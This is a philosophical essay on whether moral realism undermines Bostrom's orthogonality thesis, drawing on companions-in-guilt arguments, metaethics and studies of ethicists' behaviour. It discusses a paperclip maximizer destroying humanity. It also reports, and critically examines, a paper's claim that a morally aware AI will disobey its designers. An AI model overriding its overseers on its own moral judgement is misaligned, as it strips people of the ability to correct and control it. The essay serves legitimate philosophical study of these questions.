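# The companions-in-guilt argument against the orthogonality thesis

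## The orthogonality thesis and the argument from moral truth

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. If that is right, a superintelligence, a mind far more intelligent than human beings, need not be kind or wise. It might want something that no human being would think worth wanting.

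Some moral realists reject the thesis. They believe that there are truths about right and wrong, and that a superintelligence would discover them as surely as it discovers mathematics and physics, and would then act on them. The comparison with mathematics makes this similar to a companions-in-guilt argument, in which philosophers defend ethics by arguing that the objections to moral truths would equally undermine something we cannot give up, such as mathematics or reasons for belief. Terence Cuneo and Derek Parfit, among others, have defended ethics in this way.

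### Bostrom's thesis and the paperclip maximizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pictures intelligence and motivation as the perpendicular (hence "orthogonal") axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A system with very low intelligence may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not remain intelligent for long.

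Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something close to instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This does not include any judgement about whether the ends are sensible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Many philosophers would call that person irrational, but an economist would ask only whether the person's preferences are consistent and whether the actions serve them. Bostrom's notion is closer to the economist's, but it also includes great skill at getting results.

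The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It is neither stupid nor malicious. It would learn metallurgy, economics and human psychology because these help it make paperclips, and it would eventually turn the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips because people are made of usable matter. Bostrom also gives the examples of machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate more digits of pi.

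### Possible agents and likely ones

Bostrom limits the thesis to logical possibility in a footnote. Nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal could exist, but this does not mean that engineers would find it easy to produce the pairing they want. The thesis implies that a paperclip maximizer could exist, but the claim that the superintelligences people actually build are likely to resemble one needs separate support. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom remarks that an AI with a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but this remark is not part of the thesis.

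The usual arguments for the orthogonality thesis establish only that logic and physics allow almost any pairing of intelligence and goals. Readers often confuse this with the far stronger claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the confusion to the name, because many people take "orthogonal" in its loose statistical sense of "uncorrelated".

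A strict version of the realist's argument holds that a superintelligence with bad goals cannot exist. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds this version in the work of Olle Häggström. Most people who have pressed the argument claim only that such a superintelligence is unlikely. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. It concedes that the argument does not touch the weak claim that some possible agent pursues paperclips. Its stated target is a formulation from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the final goals an agent could have. A footnote adds that the argument also applies to a strong version of the thesis from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, on which giving an intelligent agent any particular goal involves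 no extra difficulty.

Bostrom's thesis, as worded, is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so showing that some are unlikely does not refute it. Showing this could still matter a great deal, because there would be little reason to fear paperclip maximizers if only an unusual person determined to build one could do so.

### The argument in five steps

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true) accepted or leaned towards realism, compared with about 26% for anti-realism.

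With realism in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence would come to know the truths of mathematics and science.
2. There are moral truths, and they are in no worse standing than the truths of mathematics and science.
3. So a superintelligence would come to know the moral truths.
4. Whoever knows the moral truths is moved to act on them, strongly enough to override other goals.
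5. So a superintelligence could not keep just any final goal.

The phrase "no worse standing" in step 2 has to mean both that moral truths are as real as mathematical ones and that a good enough inquirer can find them. Someone could accept the first claim and deny the second, holding that moral truths exist but can never be known, so Dung lists the denial of moral scepticism as a separate premise. Step 4 is also stronger than it may look. A paperclip maximizer could feel some moral reluctance to dismantle a city and still do it, so the argument needs moral motivation that outweighs competing motives.

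Step 5 also doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would be good for human beings. As Philosophical Disquisitions notes, that depends on what the moral truth is. If morality required making paperclips, a superintelligence with that goal would keep it.

A realist who claims only that the conclusion is likely can put "probably" into each step. The forum post on moral realism takes roughly this approach, arguing that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs constrain final goals, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. One commenter objected that premises about tendencies do not show that the conclusion is likely. The arithmetic supports this objection, because three independent steps with a probability of 80% each give a conclusion with a probability of about 51%, and a tendency may amount to much less than 80%.

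### Why different minds converge on physics and mathematics

Step 1 is the least controversial of the five. The paperclip maximizer and the counter of sand grains have different goals, but both would end up with much the same physics. If the paperclip maximizer has the wrong melting point for steel, its furnaces fail and its output falls short of the forecast. If the sand counter has the wrong theory of tides, part of the beach is under water when it starts counting. In both cases the prediction fails regardless of what the agent wants, and the agent has a reason to correct the error because accuracy serves almost any goal. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, skill at getting what you want presumably includes being able to form roughly true beliefs about the world you are trying to manipulate.

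A machine can check mathematical proofs, as a result from September 2026 illustrates. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI, building on a strategy that two mathematicians had devised, proved in 88 hours that it can, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Another AI model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step.

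Diego Córdoba, one of the two mathematicians behind the strategy, told the magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed in such a singularity. Neither that opinion nor the goals of whoever or whatever wrote the proof affected the checker's result. A paperclip maximizer and a philanthropist would get the same result if they submitted the same file. People still had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean was the one mathematicians had in mind, but once they had, differences in values could not change the result.

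The example also shows a limit of step 1. Real fluids consist of molecules and are not perfectly smooth, so the result has no immediate practical use, and a paperclip maximizer might never have asked the question. A superintelligence has a reason to look for truths that help with its goal, but step 1 establishes only that it could find other truths, not that it would look for them.

Ethics needs some counterpart to these mechanisms, and it is not obvious what that would be. Suppose the paperclip maximizer falsely believes that human suffering does not matter. This belief would not make its furnaces fail or its forecasts wrong. The machine would have reason to learn a great deal about human morality, if only to manipulate people, and it would discover some of its mistakes when people saw through its lies. But this would teach it only what people believe about right and wrong and how they will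 react. It can make all its paperclips without settling whether those beliefs are correct. A realist must therefore either name something that would correct a false moral belief or explain why reasoning could reach moral truths without such correction.

### How realists have made the case

Jonatas Müller (not Vincent Müller, who entered the debate later) argued in *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis* (2013) that conscious experience supplies evidence in ethics. On his view, we feel directly that good feelings are good and bad feelings are bad. This is the most certain knowledge we have, more certain than physics, which we learn through senses that might deceive us. A commenter named Carl restated the rest of the argument in terms that Müller largely accepted. According to this restatement, everything else that people value is a route to good feelings. An intelligent being that reflects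 on this will at first care only about its own feelings. It will then see that personal identity is an illusion and that nothing makes its own feelings special, and so it will come to give weight to the feelings of every conscious creature.

Müller thinks a superintelligence would find all this trivial. He concedes, though, that careless human designers might force a superintelligence into unethical behaviour, and that a machine without feelings would have to infer that feelings exist by watching living things, or might otherwise end up an anti-realist about morality. Carl's main objection is that people want things other than pleasure, and that programmers already write software whose preferences have nothing to do with pleasure or pain. This objection seems to me hard to answer and free of any special philosophical assumptions. To call all such preferences errors, Müller needs a standard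 of error that the agent has some reason to accept, and the certainty of feelings does not provide one.

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, relies on reasoning instead of feeling. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), he points out that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that there cannot be a married bachelor. These facts are "non-natural", meaning roughly that they are not about the physical world. Adelstein infers that an AI that can work them out could also work out the non-natural moral facts. But two subjects can both lie outside physics without sharing a method, and mathematics was a reassuring example because of its method.

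The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) uses the same comparison more cautiously in *Against Coercion*. If a proof is correct, a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial will all reach the same result, and if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. Sekatskaya claims no more than that, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them remain open questions.

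Adelstein and Sekatskaya disagree about whether recognising a moral truth would move an agent to act on it. Adelstein borrows a character from Parfit who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. A fully rational person would drop this indifference on seeing that the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is, and Adelstein argues that a fully rational machine would likewise give up paperclips in favour of happiness. Sekatskaya holds that recognising an obligation does not compel an agent to meet it, since a free agent can knowingly do wrong. *Against Coercion* nevertheless predicts that an AI which is a genuine moral agent will follow the moral truth, and will disobey its designers where their instructions conflict with it. But the paper's account of freedom supports only the claim that such an AI ought to act this way.

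Adelstein gives moral realism a probability of about 85% and the orthogonality thesis a probability near 50%. If the thesis can be false only if realism is true, these figures imply that he gives the remaining steps of the argument a probability of only about 59%, assuming realism. He also considers the thought experiment of a brilliant paperclip maximizer irrelevant because, he argues, we can just as easily imagine a brilliant mind that reasons well about everything except evolution, which it rejects, and we still expect a real superintelligence to accept evolution.

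Adelstein opens with a quotation from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose own position is milder. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson rejects only the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis and instead proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which holds that intelligence can be separated from goals, but that doing so usually takes effort. He argues that education has historically improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and that it helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. But this evidence comes only from humans. As one of Adelstein's commenters observed, a child who learns that theft hurts its victim may stop stealing, but only because the child already minded hurting people.

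One can oppose the thesis without appealing to moral truths. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from evolution that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Aaronson does invoke moral realism, but only late and conditionally. If "the pursuit and application of wisdom" is among a future AI's goals, he writes, he is "just enough of a moral realist" to think that it would not harvest our blood for iron. His AI has wisdom as a goal from the start, whereas the five-step argument has to begin with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

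## What the comparison with mathematics and evidence shows about moral truth

Step 2 of the argument is that moral truths have no worse standing than the truths of mathematics and science, and step 3 is the inference that a superintelligence would therefore come to know the moral truths. Philosophers have mostly defended claims like step 2 against moral error theory. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants, but that there are no such truths, so a claim like "cruelty is wrong" is mistaken.

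In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), Christopher Cowie sets out the usual argument for moral error theory. Someone who judges that a gratuitously cruel stranger ought to stop assumes that the stranger has a reason to stop, even if the stranger enjoys the cruelty and local custom allows it. Philosophers call this a categorical reason, one that applies to an agent whatever the agent wants. Error theorists hold that reasons for action come only from desires and conventions, so there are no categorical reasons, and every judgement that assumes one is mistaken.

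A companions-in-guilt argument applies the error theorist's reasoning against morality to something other than ethics. If that reasoning would also rule out reasons for believing what the evidence supports, the error theorist must either accept that result or admit that the original argument proves too much. This makes error theory harder to defend, but it does not explain what categorical reasons are or how anyone detects them. In a collection of essays discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Richard Joyce also objects that people who argue this way confuse error theory with one argument for it, and that the theory might be true even if that argument fails.

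### Cuneo's core argument

Terence Cuneo developed the strategy at book length in *The Normative Web* (2007), which compares moral facts, such as an act's being wrong, with epistemic facts, such as a belief's being justified or irrational. James Lenman, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives its core argument roughly as follows.

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either.
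2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

Cuneo supports the first premise by examining six features of moral facts that critics find objectionable. Moral facts depend on ordinary ones, so two acts alike in every ordinary respect cannot differ morally. They supply reasons that are supposed to motivate by themselves, and these reasons are categorical. They do not fit easily into a scientific picture of the world, they seem to explain little else, and people disagree about them deeply and without end. Cuneo argues that epistemic facts have all six features. The categorical nature of epistemic reasons is the easiest to see. Silvan Wittwer, in *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, gives the example of statistics on human lifespans, which are a reason to believe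 that you will die before your 120th birthday even if you desperately want to live longer.

Two of the features fit less well. Nobody chooses their beliefs, so it is odd to describe reasons for belief as motivating. Cuneo replies that epistemic reasons bear on intentions as well as beliefs, and moral reasons on beliefs as well as intentions. Disagreement about evidence also looks milder than disagreement about ethics. Cuneo replies that the two subjects are so entangled that disputes in one would inevitably spread to the other, and points to lasting disagreements over human nature and religious belief. This reply may work against an error theorist, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to reach step 3, because if people disagree about evidence as stubbornly as they do about right and wrong, the comparison gives no reason to expect different minds to converge on either.

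The main argument that there are epistemic facts is that denying them is self-defeating. If there is a reason to believe the denial, then there is at least one epistemic fact, and the denial is false. If the denial is true, nobody has any reason to believe it, or anything else. Cuneo adds that no belief would then be justified or irrational, and that no argument could support its conclusion, because premises support a conclusion by being evidence for it.

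Several error theorists reply that a theory can be true even if nobody has a categorical reason to believe it, so denying that such reasons exist is awkward to defend but not inconsistent. Jonas Olson, one of them, adds that reasons that depend on a person's goals would remain. For example, a doctor who wants a patient to recover would still have a reason to follow the evidence.

### Parfit's truths and the conditions for agreement

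In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit defends what he calls irreducibly normative truths. These are truths about what we have reason to do, want or believe, and they cannot be restated as facts of physics or psychology. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter* describes some of them as self-evident, including the truth that we can have reasons to prevent others from suffering agony.

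Critics ask where in the world irreducibly normative truths could be. Parfit answers, in *Responses* (2017) as elsewhere, that fundamental normative truths are like mathematical or logical necessities and do not commit us to any strange additional part of reality. There is a prime number between 8 and 12, and nobody thinks the number 11 must have a location for this to be true. Parfit also appeals to reasons for belief. People who reject all irreducibly normative truths cannot consistently add that we ought to accept their view, since that would be a normative truth too. This argument is close to Cuneo's and meets the same reply.

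The comparison with mathematics looks weakest where thoughtful people disagree. Kant and Bentham disagreed about what we ought to do, and neither was ignorant or confused. Parfit responds in part that the best versions of three leading moral theories, Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist, largely agree. He also predicts that everyone would have similar normative beliefs if they all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully reflected on the relevant arguments, and were free of distorting influences.

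A superintelligence would know the facts and understand the arguments better than any philosopher, but it is less certain that it would reflect on them carefully. A paperclip maximizer would study Kant's arguments only as far as this helped it deal with people who knew them. It also might not share our moral concepts. It could learn to apply the word "wrong" exactly as English speakers do, in order to predict them, but never use the word in deciding what to do itself.

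The condition about distorting influences is the hardest to apply. A machine has no salary, church or family to protect, all of which can distort human moral thinking. But it is unclear whether a fixation on paperclips counts as a distortion. If it does, Parfit's prediction does not apply to the paperclip maximizer, the agent in dispute. If it does not, realists need a reason to expect agreement from a mind that may start with none of our intuitions. Parfit's examples of convergence come from human philosophers, who share a great deal before they start to argue.

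### Cowie's departure board

Cowie uses an everyday case to argue against the comparison with evidence. A station departure board shows a train leaving at 8:25. This seems to give the traveller a categorical reason to believe that the train leaves at 8:25, one that holds whether or not she wants to believe it. But an error theorist who already denies that torturing the innocent is wrong will have little trouble denying this too. She accepts that the board makes an 8:25 departure more probable, and denies only that there is a categorical reason to believe in it.

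Cowie calls the connection that the error theorist accepts "evidential support". Evidence e supports a hypothesis h, given background information b, when P(h | e and b) is greater than P(h | b). To stop the error theorist from separating reasons for belief from evidential support, the realist has to say that the two are the same thing. A reason for belief is then a fact about probability, which is not especially mysterious. Nobody has a similar translation for moral reasons. The obvious candidate would be facts about what satisfies the agent's desires, but categorical reasons by definition do not depend on those. The charge against morality would then not apply to evidence, so evidence would not be a companion in guilt. If the realist says instead that a reason for belief is something more than evidential support, the error theorist can accept the support and deny the rest.

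Cowie thinks there is more to a reason than support. Suppose you have evidence about the number of pebbles on a stranger's drive, but no interest in the answer or use for it. The evidence supports a particular number, but it does not follow that you ought to form a belief about it. On this view, reasons for belief resemble legal reasons. An unjust law can give someone a legal reason to do something terrible without giving them any genuine reason to do it.

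Chris Heathwood had already argued for a disanalogy of this kind in *Moral and epistemic open-question arguments* (2009). He claimed that we can plausibly identify epistemic facts with descriptive facts, but that we can't plausibly do the same with moral facts. Cowie borrows one of his examples, in which wet streets make it reasonable to think that it rained because they make rain more probable, and not the other way round. *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity* responds that analysing epistemic concepts in descriptive terms is much harder than Heathwood claims.

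Rach Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, also defends the comparison, arguing that moral and epistemic reasons are the same relation holding between different things. Dinosaur bones are a reason to believe that dinosaurs existed, and a person's danger is a reason to save her. These two uses of "reason" have far more in common than the uses of "bank" in "river bank" and "high-street bank". If the relation is the same, anyone who accepts reasons for belief already accepts the relation, and moral reasons are just further instances of it. Cosker-Rowland compares this to the case of a parent who discovers that their small daughter inexplicably knows the population and favourite dish of a remote island. The parent should then not be especially sceptical of her answers to further questions about the island, though they should still doubt clairvoyants in general as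 much as before.

This reply addressed an earlier paper in which Cowie assumed, for the sake of argument, that epistemic reasons are no easier to reduce to ordinary facts than moral ones. Cosker-Rowland grants that if epistemic reasons were easier to reduce, we would have a reason to think the two relations differ. The departure board example is meant to make the realist confront that possibility, so the reply does not defeat the example. Cowie also suggests that the relations might differ because a person can form a belief without any relevant desire but, on the standard account of action, cannot act intentionally without one.

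Ramon Das thinks the two sides disagree mainly about whether the concept of an epistemic reason is strongly categorical, and much less about whether such reasons exist. Error theorists insist that moral reasons are not merely relative to some end or standard, since otherwise they would be easy to accept. Das argues that the grounds they give for this apply equally to epistemic reasons, so they cannot treat moral reasons as categorical and epistemic reasons as harmless. This is a serious challenge to error theorists who want to keep evidence out of the dispute, but they can still accept that the concept of an epistemic reason is categorical and deny that any such reasons exist.

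*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) defends the parity of moral and epistemic reasons against error theorists' attempts to avoid it. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) replies that such a defense will do little to persuade people who already disbelieve in categorical normativity, and that the argument therefore lacks the power its supporters expect. This reply concerns whom the argument can persuade, and leaves open whether there are categorical reasons for a superintelligence to discover.

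Lenman's review of Cuneo gives a different account of why evidence matters to everyone. He imagines a book that describes, accurately and in detail, which methods catch the most fish. A race of intelligent cows admires the research but has little practical interest in it, because cows eat grass. A race of intelligent seals also admires the book's accuracy, but they immediately treat the facts as guidance about what to do, and "good at catching fish" becomes the name of a virtue. Lenman thinks we are like the seals when it comes to evidence, because we all share an interest in getting things right.

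Accuracy serves almost any goal, which would explain, without appeal to categorical reasons, why a superintelligence must respect evidence. Cuneo objects that one can imagine bizarre sets of desires that accuracy would not serve, but a superintelligence able to outwit humanity is unlikely to have one of them. The paperclip maximizer therefore has reason to care about evidence, as the seals in Lenman's story have reason to care about fishing. It could still be as indifferent to ethics as the cows are to fishing, and the cows have not overlooked any fact about fishing.

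### Proof and agreement in mathematics

Justin Clarke-Doane's book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) examines in detail whether mathematics is a better companion because mathematicians can prove things. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane (2024) summarizes the book as arguing that our mathematical beliefs have no better claim than our moral beliefs to be self-evident, provable or justified by experience.

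A proof shows that a theorem follows from axioms. Clarke-Doane (2014) points out in *Moral Epistemology* that anybody could derive moral theorems from moral axioms of their choice in the same way. Mathematics would have an advantage if its axioms were self-evident, but many are less obvious than the theorems they imply. The Axiom of Replacement in set theory says, roughly, that if you apply a definable rule to every member of a set, the results also form a set. The axiom implies that extremely large infinities exist, and hardly anyone would call it self-evident. It is plausible because it lets mathematicians prove other things that already seemed right. They adjust general principles and particular judgements until the two fit together, which is also how many moral philosophers say they work.

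Mathematicians also agree less than they appear to. Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of calculus, and Edward Nelson rejected even the axiom that every natural number has a successor. Few mathematicians have a firm view about which axioms are true, and those who do notoriously disagree. But only error theorists about mathematics seem to deny that 1 + 1 = 2, just as only moral error theorists seem to deny that burning babies for fun is wrong.

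Clarke-Doane, in *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, asks what mathematicians agree about when they accept that there are infinitely many primes. They may agree only that this follows in classical logic from certain axioms. The computer check of the Navier–Stokes proof likewise showed only that the result follows from axioms. A moral theorist could write a set of principles in Lean and have the computer confirm what follows from them, but this would not show whether the principles were true.

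The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed another difference. Scientists need mathematics to explain what they observe, but they never seem to need moral principles. Clarke-Doane replies that usefulness in explanation may not show that mathematical claims are true in the realist's sense. A function can help explain why the moon orbits the sun as it does, but it does not pull on the moon, and we may be able to restate the physics without it. This is a serious reply to Harman, but it gives little support to step 3, because a superintelligence needs calculus to run its factories whether or not functions really exist, and it has no comparable need for moral theory.

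### If many systems are equally true

Clarke-Doane does not conclude that mathematics and ethics are alike in every way. If two straight lines cross a third, and the inner angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines must eventually meet in Euclidean geometry but need not in hyperbolic geometry. Each geometry is consistent if the other is, and each is true of its own kind of line. In pure mathematics, asking which geometry is correct amounts to asking which kind of line you mean. *Objectivity and Evaluation* extends this idea, called pluralism, to set theory and much else, though *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (Clarke-Doane 2024) makes an exception for arithmetic.

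Pluralism helps explain how mathematicians could be reliable. If every consistent set theory describes some real structure, mathematicians who had adopted different axioms would still have described something real. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, argues that pluralism reconciles realism with disagreement over axioms, but that the same approach is not available in ethics.

Suppose that in ethics there are two rival and equally real properties, being what we ought to do and being what we ought* to do. Perhaps we ought to kill one person to save five, but ought* not to. Someone who knows both facts still has to act, and can still wonder whether to do what they ought to do or what they ought* to do. Stipulating which property the word "ought" refers to doesn't settle what to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that no fact settles this, not even a moral fact.

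Das objects that if moral pluralism leaves open what to do, then mathematical pluralism leaves open what to believe. Sarah McGrath suggests that "ought" may have no rivals, as some philosophers hold about consciousness. Clarke-Doane answers McGrath that one could still ask whether to be guided by moral facts at all. *The Normative Pluriverse* criticises how Clarke-Doane presents the challenge, but recasts it as a problem for an important form of realism.

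If moral pluralism is true, step 3 becomes easy to establish but loses most of its value. A superintelligence could discover truths about ought, ought* and indefinitely many other such properties, perhaps including one on which paperclips come first. Cuneo, following Philippa Foot, holds that a norm counts as moral only if it has the right kind of relevance to human flourishing, so a realist might object that this last property has nothing to do with morality. The paperclip maximizer could accept this point about the word "moral" and still follow the norm that puts paperclips first.

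### From existence to discovery

Even if there is only one set of moral truths, a superintelligence needs some way to find them. Wittwer examines an argument based on this difficulty. On this argument, natural selection favoured true beliefs about predators and food because false ones got our ancestors killed, but it favoured moral beliefs, such as the belief that we have special duties to our relatives, because they helped our ancestors survive, an explanation that works equally well whether or not they are true. If moral facts do nothing to explain our moral beliefs, we have no reason to think moral facts exist.

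Wittwer argues that reasons for belief cannot serve as companions in guilt for moral facts. To show that epistemic facts are equally unnecessary, a philosopher would have to offer reasons for believing it, and so would rely on the facts that the argument tells us to reject. Epistemic facts therefore escape an objection that still applies to moral facts. A superintelligence might explain the whole history of human morality, from kin selection to the abolition of slavery, without needing any moral facts.

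In an answer that bears directly on step 3, Parfit argues that natural selection gave human beings a general ability to respond to reasons, much as it gave giraffes long necks. That ability helped our ancestors find food, and it now lets us discover mathematics that would have been useless to them. It may also let us discover moral truths. A superintelligence would presumably have more of this ability. But his account leaves open what would correct a false moral belief.

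Cuneo and Cosker-Rowland defend the existence of moral facts or reasons but do not offer a procedure for discovering them, so the companions-in-guilt arguments do not fill this gap. The best case for step 3 starts from human moral knowledge. If people can know by reflection that agony is bad, it is hard to see what would prevent a far better reasoner from learning this too, provided that it understood what agony is. If people know no moral truths, the existence of such truths gives no reason to think that a machine would know them. Humans might also know some moral truths because of feelings that the machine does not have. The machine would then have to rely on our testimony and would need some way to tell which of us are right.

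## Whether knowing a moral truth moves the knower

Suppose a superintelligence has discovered the moral truths and knows that it would be wrong to take people apart for the iron in their blood. Step 4 of the argument is that this knowledge would move it to refrain, strongly enough to override its other goals.

### Belief, desire and moral judgement

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, and Hume thought the same about beliefs concerning right and wrong. In *Normativity*, Parfit (2006) describes and rejects the modern version of this view, on which a belief can motivate us only in combination with an independent desire, one that the belief did not itself produce. On this view, a paperclip maximizer that knew killing was wrong but had no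 desire to avoid wrongdoing would carry on killing.

Moral judgements seem more closely tied to action than beliefs about the weather. If a friend says that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak without any reluctance, we may doubt that she meant it. Motivational internalists make the general claim that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required is necessarily motivated to some degree to do it. Motivational externalists hold that someone can sincerely make that judgement and have no motivation to act on it. They point to the amoralist, someone who appears to understand morality well but does not care about it, and internalists have to argue that this appearance is misleading.

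Realists cannot easily combine internalism with the Humean theory. If moral judgements are beliefs, and beliefs never motivate by themselves, then someone could make a moral judgement and feel no motivation. Some philosophers keep both views by denying that moral judgements are beliefs, but this gives up the moral truths the argument starts from. A defender of step 4 must therefore either reject the Humean theory or show that every intelligent agent already wants to do what is right.

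### The internalist argument

Dung explains that if internalism is true, a superintelligence that knew the moral truths would necessarily be motivated to act on them, which would complete the realist's case. In the 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% externalism. About 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, so roughly 27% would hold both views if the two were unrelated. The real share is probably smaller because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

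Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal, practically rational, or meet some similar condition. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. Many internalists also think other motives can override the moral one. If they are right, step 4 fails even for an agent that feels some moral motivation.

Dung grants the strongest version of internalism for the sake of argument, but replies that it is a claim about concepts and doesn't predict what moral knowledge will cause. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give sound moral advice, yet feel no inclination to follow any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she makes genuine moral judgements. Perhaps she uses "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong, or perhaps she has not fully mastered the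 word. Similarly, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips without hesitation. Dung remarks that internalism offers no comfort here, since it implies only that the superintelligence did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

This reply also exposes a difficulty in the five-step argument, because "know" has to mean the same thing in steps 3 and 4. If someone can know that killing is wrong without being moved by it, as the amoral professor does, a superintelligence could plausibly acquire that knowledge by study, but it might not care. If knowing also requires being moved, step 4 becomes much easier to defend, but the comparison with mathematics no longer supports step 3. A machine can learn number theory without acquiring any new desires, so its skill at number theory is no evidence that it would acquire the desires this kind of moral knowledge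 requires.

An internalist could answer that a deep enough understanding of morality produces the desire to act morally. This is a causal claim, and researchers can look for evidence of it in people.

### The conduct of ethics professors

If moral understanding tends to produce moral motivation, one might expect people who spend their careers on ethics to behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethicists in the United States with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments there. The professors rated various kinds of behaviour as morally good or bad, and later in the questionnaire described their own conduct. On some issues, the researchers also checked behaviour directly, using voting records and emails written to look like messages from students.

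About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors from other departments. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. The ethicists did slightly better on another measure, with 27% reporting that they never ate it, compared with 20% and 14%. All three groups voted about 1.1 times a year.

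Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined 17 measures of behaviour, ranging from organ donation to slamming doors at conferences. They counted a breach of some norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1% of 9,568 observations of other philosophers. The ethicists did not live up to their own opinions more consistently either. The overall correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for everyone else.

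These figures count against the idea that moral reflection, at least as professors practise it, reliably improves conduct. They bear on machines only indirectly. The studies compare people who have thought a lot about ethics with people who have thought about it less, and nearly all of them presumably had ordinary human sympathies to begin with. Nobody knows which of them, if any, had found the moral truth. The norms are also debatable, and all the research comes from one group.

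A defender of step 4 can also blame human weakness. Adelstein, answering a similar objection about clever psychopaths, says that most humans suffer from akrasia, the failure to do what one thinks best, and that a fully rational AI would not. This is a fair point about the professors who disapprove of eating meat but still do it. But a machine might also lack the sympathy that helps people act on their moral beliefs, and the studies do not show which difference would matter more.

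### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom observes that the Humean theory would support the orthogonality thesis, but he does not rely on it. He describes four ways the thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves.

- An agent may have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that its moral beliefs produce.
- High intelligence may not bring with it the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
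- A highly intelligent system may have such an alien constitution that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.
- An agent may have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires, or that it would need in order to comprehend the moral facts fully.

The reply about standing desires is the only one on which the superintelligence knows the moral truths but they need not determine what it does. On the replies about missing beliefs and missing faculties, it lacks the relevant knowledge, so these replies are objections to step 3. The reply about the alien mind is harder to classify. Such a mind does not know moral truths in the ordinary sense if it has nothing like beliefs, and they cannot move it in the ordinary sense if it has nothing like desires.

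In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Adelstein quotes and rejects the reply about standing desires. He argues that humans have overcome some of the strong desires and aversions evolution gave them by reflection, including moral objections that rested only on disgust. A machine with a powerful urge to make paperclips could likewise overcome it. Once the machine experienced pleasure, Adelstein argues, it would realise that pleasure was more worth bringing about than paperclips. He adds that engineers train AI systems by reinforcement learning and cannot simply write values into them. This makes it uncertain what a system will end up wanting, but it is no reason to expect its desires to be weak or moral.

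The human examples support Adelstein less than they seem to. People who stop condemning something that merely disgusts them usually also care about fairness or harm, and those concerns outweigh the disgust. A machine whose only final goal is making paperclips has no other concern that reflection could strengthen. Dung also suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like our basic drives, such as the desire to breathe, which people do not reason themselves out of.

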